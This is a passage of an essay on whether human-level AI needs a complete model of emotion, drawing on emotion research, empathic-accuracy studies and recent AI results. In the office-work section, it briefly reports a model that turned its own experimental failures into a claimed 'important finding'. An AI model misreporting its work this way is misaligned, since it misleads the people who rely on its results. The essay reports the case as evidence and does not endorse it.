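None of these projects aimed to predict how a particular person would feel about something that had just happened. Ashokkumar and colleagues mainly predicted average answers to survey questions after people had read a message. Centaur predicts choices in laboratory tasks. Park and colleagues tested attitudes, personality and decisions about money. Peng and colleagues tested mostly attitudes, judgements and intentions. The German panel covers people's circumstances and habits. The personality tests come closest to emotion because they include questions such as how easily a person gets upset, but these concern the person's usual feelings.

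Emotional reactions may well be harder to predict than attitudes. An attitude to hiring algorithms probably changes little between Monday and Saturday, while anger can come and go within an hour. Zhang and Ma tested twins on data from people surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, hardly improved their predictions. If a twin of Anna made as little use of this week's events, it would miss much of what decides her mood. On the other hand, an event like an insult from a friend affects most people strongly and in a fairly obvious way, so a model that is told about it has more to go on than one predicting an answer to a survey question about algorithms.

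Researchers would also have trouble building a retest benchmark for emotion. They can ask Anna twice, two weeks apart, how she would feel about an imagined party. But they cannot repeat a real party, because the second time she would already know what her friends had said about her.

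## Whether human-level AI needs a complete model of emotion

Language models still predict individuals poorly, but this is an obstacle to human-level AI only if the second premise of the argument from complexity is true and human-level AI needs a complete model of emotion. Several well-known researchers have argued that intelligence needs emotion, which could mean three different things. A machine might need something of its own that works like emotion, such as a way of dropping one task for a more urgent one. It might need to understand people's emotions well enough to deal with them. Or it might need a complete model of human emotion, which is the only one of the three needs that would support the argument from complexity.

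### The case that intelligence needs emotion

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as products of the interaction between motives, beliefs and perceptions. If a household robot is carrying soup to the table when a child screams, the scream creates a new motive to help, which disturbs the robot's task. The disturbance may continue until the robot finds out that the child is safe. Simon had already proposed that urgent needs interrupt other work, but Sloman and Croucher asked how a whole mind would have to be designed for motives to compete in this way.

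Sloman and Croucher thought that a robot with many motives and limited powers, in a world it could only partly predict, would very probably have emotions. In a 1990 newsgroup discussion, Sloman agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. On this view, emotions come with intelligence, so engineers would not need a model of emotion before they started. A robot that hears a child scream needs something that works like emotion, but it needs to know little about the child's feelings beyond the fact that a scream is urgent.

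The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his argument on patients with brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had held a good job until surgeons removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot's intelligence, memory and language still tested as normal or better. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents, and he lost his job, savings and marriage. He talked about all this without showing distress. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, then immediately accepted the one Damasio suggested.

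Damasio explained such cases with what he called somatic markers. When people consider an option, gut feelings from earlier experiences mark it as promising or dangerous, so they can reject most options before reasoning about the rest. Without these feelings, someone can list reasons indefinitely. If Damasio was right, a machine that makes decisions in everyday life would need something that does the same job.

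Elliot's case is weak evidence that intelligence needs a model of other people's emotions. He did well on tests that asked how a social situation would probably develop and how someone might solve a social problem. He apparently still understood other people quite well, but could no longer use that knowledge to run his own life.

Sloman later objected to the inference from such patients because the damage might affect a mechanism that both emotions and good decisions depend on. Similarly, a flat battery silences a car's horn and stops the engine from starting, even though the engine doesn't need the horn.

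### The gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the theory with a game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card in play money and two pay $50, but some cards also make the player lose money.

| | Won on ten cards | Lost on ten cards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each high-paying deck | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
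| Each low-paying deck | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the low-paying decks, while patients like Elliot kept going back to the high-paying ones. In 1997 the researchers reported that healthy players sweated slightly before choosing from a bad deck and began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them, as if guided by a gut feeling.

The main criticism is that players knew more than the researchers had realised. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. If so, their good choices don't show that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them.

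Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested in 2005 that the patients might instead have failed because they had trouble changing their minds. The bad decks look attractive at first because the heavy losses come later, so a player has to unlearn a first impression. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did as well as healthy people.

A program could do well at this game by tracking the average result from each of the four decks. After taking ten cards from each, it would have broken even and found that the bad decks lose $25 a card and the good ones gain $25. If it took its remaining 60 cards from the good decks, it would finish $1,500 ahead. A defender of Damasio could fairly say that these averages are the program's gut feelings, but that makes the requirement easy to meet, at least in a game with four options. Everyday life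 has far more options and much less regular feedback, and the gambling task doesn't show how elaborate a machine's equivalent of gut feelings would have to be in those conditions.

### Picard and Minsky

Picard drew on Damasio's patients in a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book, both called *Affective Computing*. She argued that computers would need to recognise and express emotions to be genuinely intelligent and deal naturally with people, and that they might also need to have emotions. She did not think every computer needed these abilities.

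Picard's argument covers both having something like emotion and understanding people's emotions. A computer needs the second for its work with people. A tutoring program, for example, will teach better if it notices that a pupil is frustrated. But a human teacher can notice this without knowing how the pupil would react to everything else, and so could a program.

Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". He described getting sleepy while working on a problem, then imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him working for a while. In Minsky's theory, the part of his mind responsible for work had used anger to hold off the part responsible for sleep. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described emotions more generally as ways of thinking that each switch some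 mental resources on and others off.

This also requires a machine to have something that works like emotion, but it does not require an accurate model of anyone else. In Minsky's story, his anger at Challenger kept him working even though it rested on a false prediction, because he admitted that the problem would not have interested Challenger.

Boden's demand for a complete theory of human psychology goes well beyond what Sloman, Damasio, Picard or Minsky argued for. Someone could accept all four arguments and still reject the second premise.

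### How well people read one another

A simple reason to reject the claim that human-level AI needs a complete model of emotion is that people have human-level intelligence without complete models of one another. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure how much people know about each other's thoughts and feelings. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* defines empathic accuracy as the ability to correctly infer other people's changing thoughts and feelings.

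In a typical study, researchers film two people talking. One of them watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. The other watches the same moments and guesses what those thoughts or feelings were. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* explains how the guesses are scored. Independent judges give a guess two points if it has essentially the same content as the real thought, one point if it is similar and none if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points.

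Suppose Anna writes down ten thoughts and a friend tries to guess them, getting one right, coming close on four and missing five. With two points for each correct guess and one for each close guess, the friend earns six of 20 points, or 30%. In Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%, against a baseline of about 5%. He also said that married couples are comparable to best friends and that he had never seen anyone score 100%.

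Some couples do worse. In the study of demand behaviour, men averaged 20% accuracy in guessing their partners' thoughts, about the same as Ickes's strangers. They were still quite content with their relationships, rating their quality at nearly 40 out of 45 on average.

The test is strict because it requires people to guess the content of a thought, not just whether it was pleasant. If Anna was thinking "I want to go home" and her friend guessed "I'm annoyed with Tom", the friend may get no points, but has still noticed that she is unhappy and might suggest leaving. Low scores are good evidence that people lack a complete model of one another, but not that they are hopeless at noticing emotions.

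The skill does not belong mainly to a few gifted people, either. *Reading Between the Minds* reports that after two decades of research, psychologists still had trouble identifying what makes someone good at it. In that study, accuracy varied more from one thought to the next than between the people guessing or the people they were trying to read. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of digital twins.

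Reading a partner's thoughts and feelings more accurately also helps a relationship less than one might expect. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* describes the link between empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction as weak but robust, and distinguishes accuracy from the feeling of being understood. *Love Lost in Translation* reports that reading a partner's thoughts more accurately reduces intimacy when the partner is looking at an attractive potential mate.

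A critic could answer that people manage with so little because they are all human. Anna's friend can imagine being in her place as a rough guide, while a machine that feels nothing would need a detailed model. This reasonably explains why a machine might have to learn more than a person, but its model would only have to be as good as the human guesswork it replaced. Rapaport has argued that AI only has to perform within the human range, and people are not very accurate at reading a stranger's thoughts.

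### What AI has done without a complete model

The weak results for digital twins show that AI is far from having a complete model of people, so it did without one in everything it had achieved by December 2026. The most striking achievement was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of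 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof shows that a machine can do some of the hardest intellectual work without a complete model of emotion. It is much weaker evidence against Minsky or Sloman, because Claude may well have something that works like emotion. Anthropic researchers steered an earlier Claude model with emotion vectors and found that the vectors changed its choices. Such patterns may or may not have helped with the proof. The proof also reveals little about work that involves other people, because mathematics doesn't require dealing with anyone's feelings.

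Persuasion is a better test of that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

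In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Everyone they talked to had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than an unrelated chat did, and Claude raised 21.3p more. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

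The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. In the first experiment they wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers later gave 43 of the debaters extra coaching and limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages. Its 4.1-point advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across people and AI alike, persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

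These findings make it hard to argue that influencing someone takes a detailed model of that person. For the donations, Claude used the same strategy with everybody, explaining with concrete facts what a gift would achieve. In the policy debates, the AI kept its advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups of the people it talked to. Even with its speed and length limited, it was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

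The persuasion results are weaker evidence of emotional skill. A conversation about housing policy is less emotionally demanding than one with Anna after the party, and the persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why AI failed at office work

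Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to automate its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65% of what the group expects. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

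Mantell and Stewart (2026) give more detail about such failures in *The Epoch Brief*, describing 11 tasks from an earlier round in October. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

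Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give two examples of what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

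The reasons Epoch AI's researchers gave were about judgement, design and the interpretation of results, not emotion. The cluttered chart is the closest to an exception, because a good designer has to know how much a reader can take in. But that is knowledge about attention, and it applies to nearly all readers.

A follower of Damasio might compare the models to his patient Elliot, because they have a great deal of knowledge but trouble telling what matters. A human researcher might have felt uneasy when nearly a quarter of the runs came back empty. The comparison may be right, though nothing in Epoch AI's tests could confirm it. If it is, the models would need to get better at recognizing suspicious results, an ability that works like emotion. A complete model of other people's feelings would not have helped GPT-6 Astra detect that its output limit was too low.

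The tests were also unlikely to reveal emotional failings. The models worked alone, with no colleague to reassure or angry client to calm, so a model that passed every task might still be terrible at managing people.

### Definitions of human-level AI

Whether human-level AI needs emotional competence depends on what "human-level" means. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that requires an AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He explicitly excludes dealing with other people, along with most actual jobs, so a machine could meet this definition with very little emotional skill. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

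Other definitions are stricter. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition without doing every job that depends on emotion, but it probably couldn't skip many, since teaching, nursing, selling and managing all involve other people's feelings. It would have to respond to pupils or patients as competently as a good teacher or nurse, who sometimes misreads them.

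Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, prefers to say that AI is about cognition, which he takes to include emotion as well as belief, planning and perception. By this definition, an AI without emotional abilities would be unfinished. But he argues that intelligence need not be human intelligence, so a machine's emotional abilities could differ from ours.

| What "human-level" means | Is emotional competence necessary? | To what standard? |
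| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Hardly | Enough to write suitably for a reader |
| Doing better than people at most paid work | Very probably | Competent response, as good as a skilled professional's |
| Covering all of human cognition | Yes | Within the range of human ability |
| Passing as a person in Turing's imitation game | Yes | Reactions that are typical of people |
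| Passing as one particular person to those who know them | Yes | Individual prediction good enough to convince a sister or close friend |
| Being right about every person in every situation | Yes | A complete model |

Passing as Anna in front of her sister is far harder than the tasks in the rows above, and the poor results for digital twins are strong evidence against any claim that AI can do it now. Still, it requires only a good model of one person, and her sister would forgive an occasional surprise because the real Anna surprises her too. The second premise is true only under the definition of human level in the last row, which people themselves don't meet.
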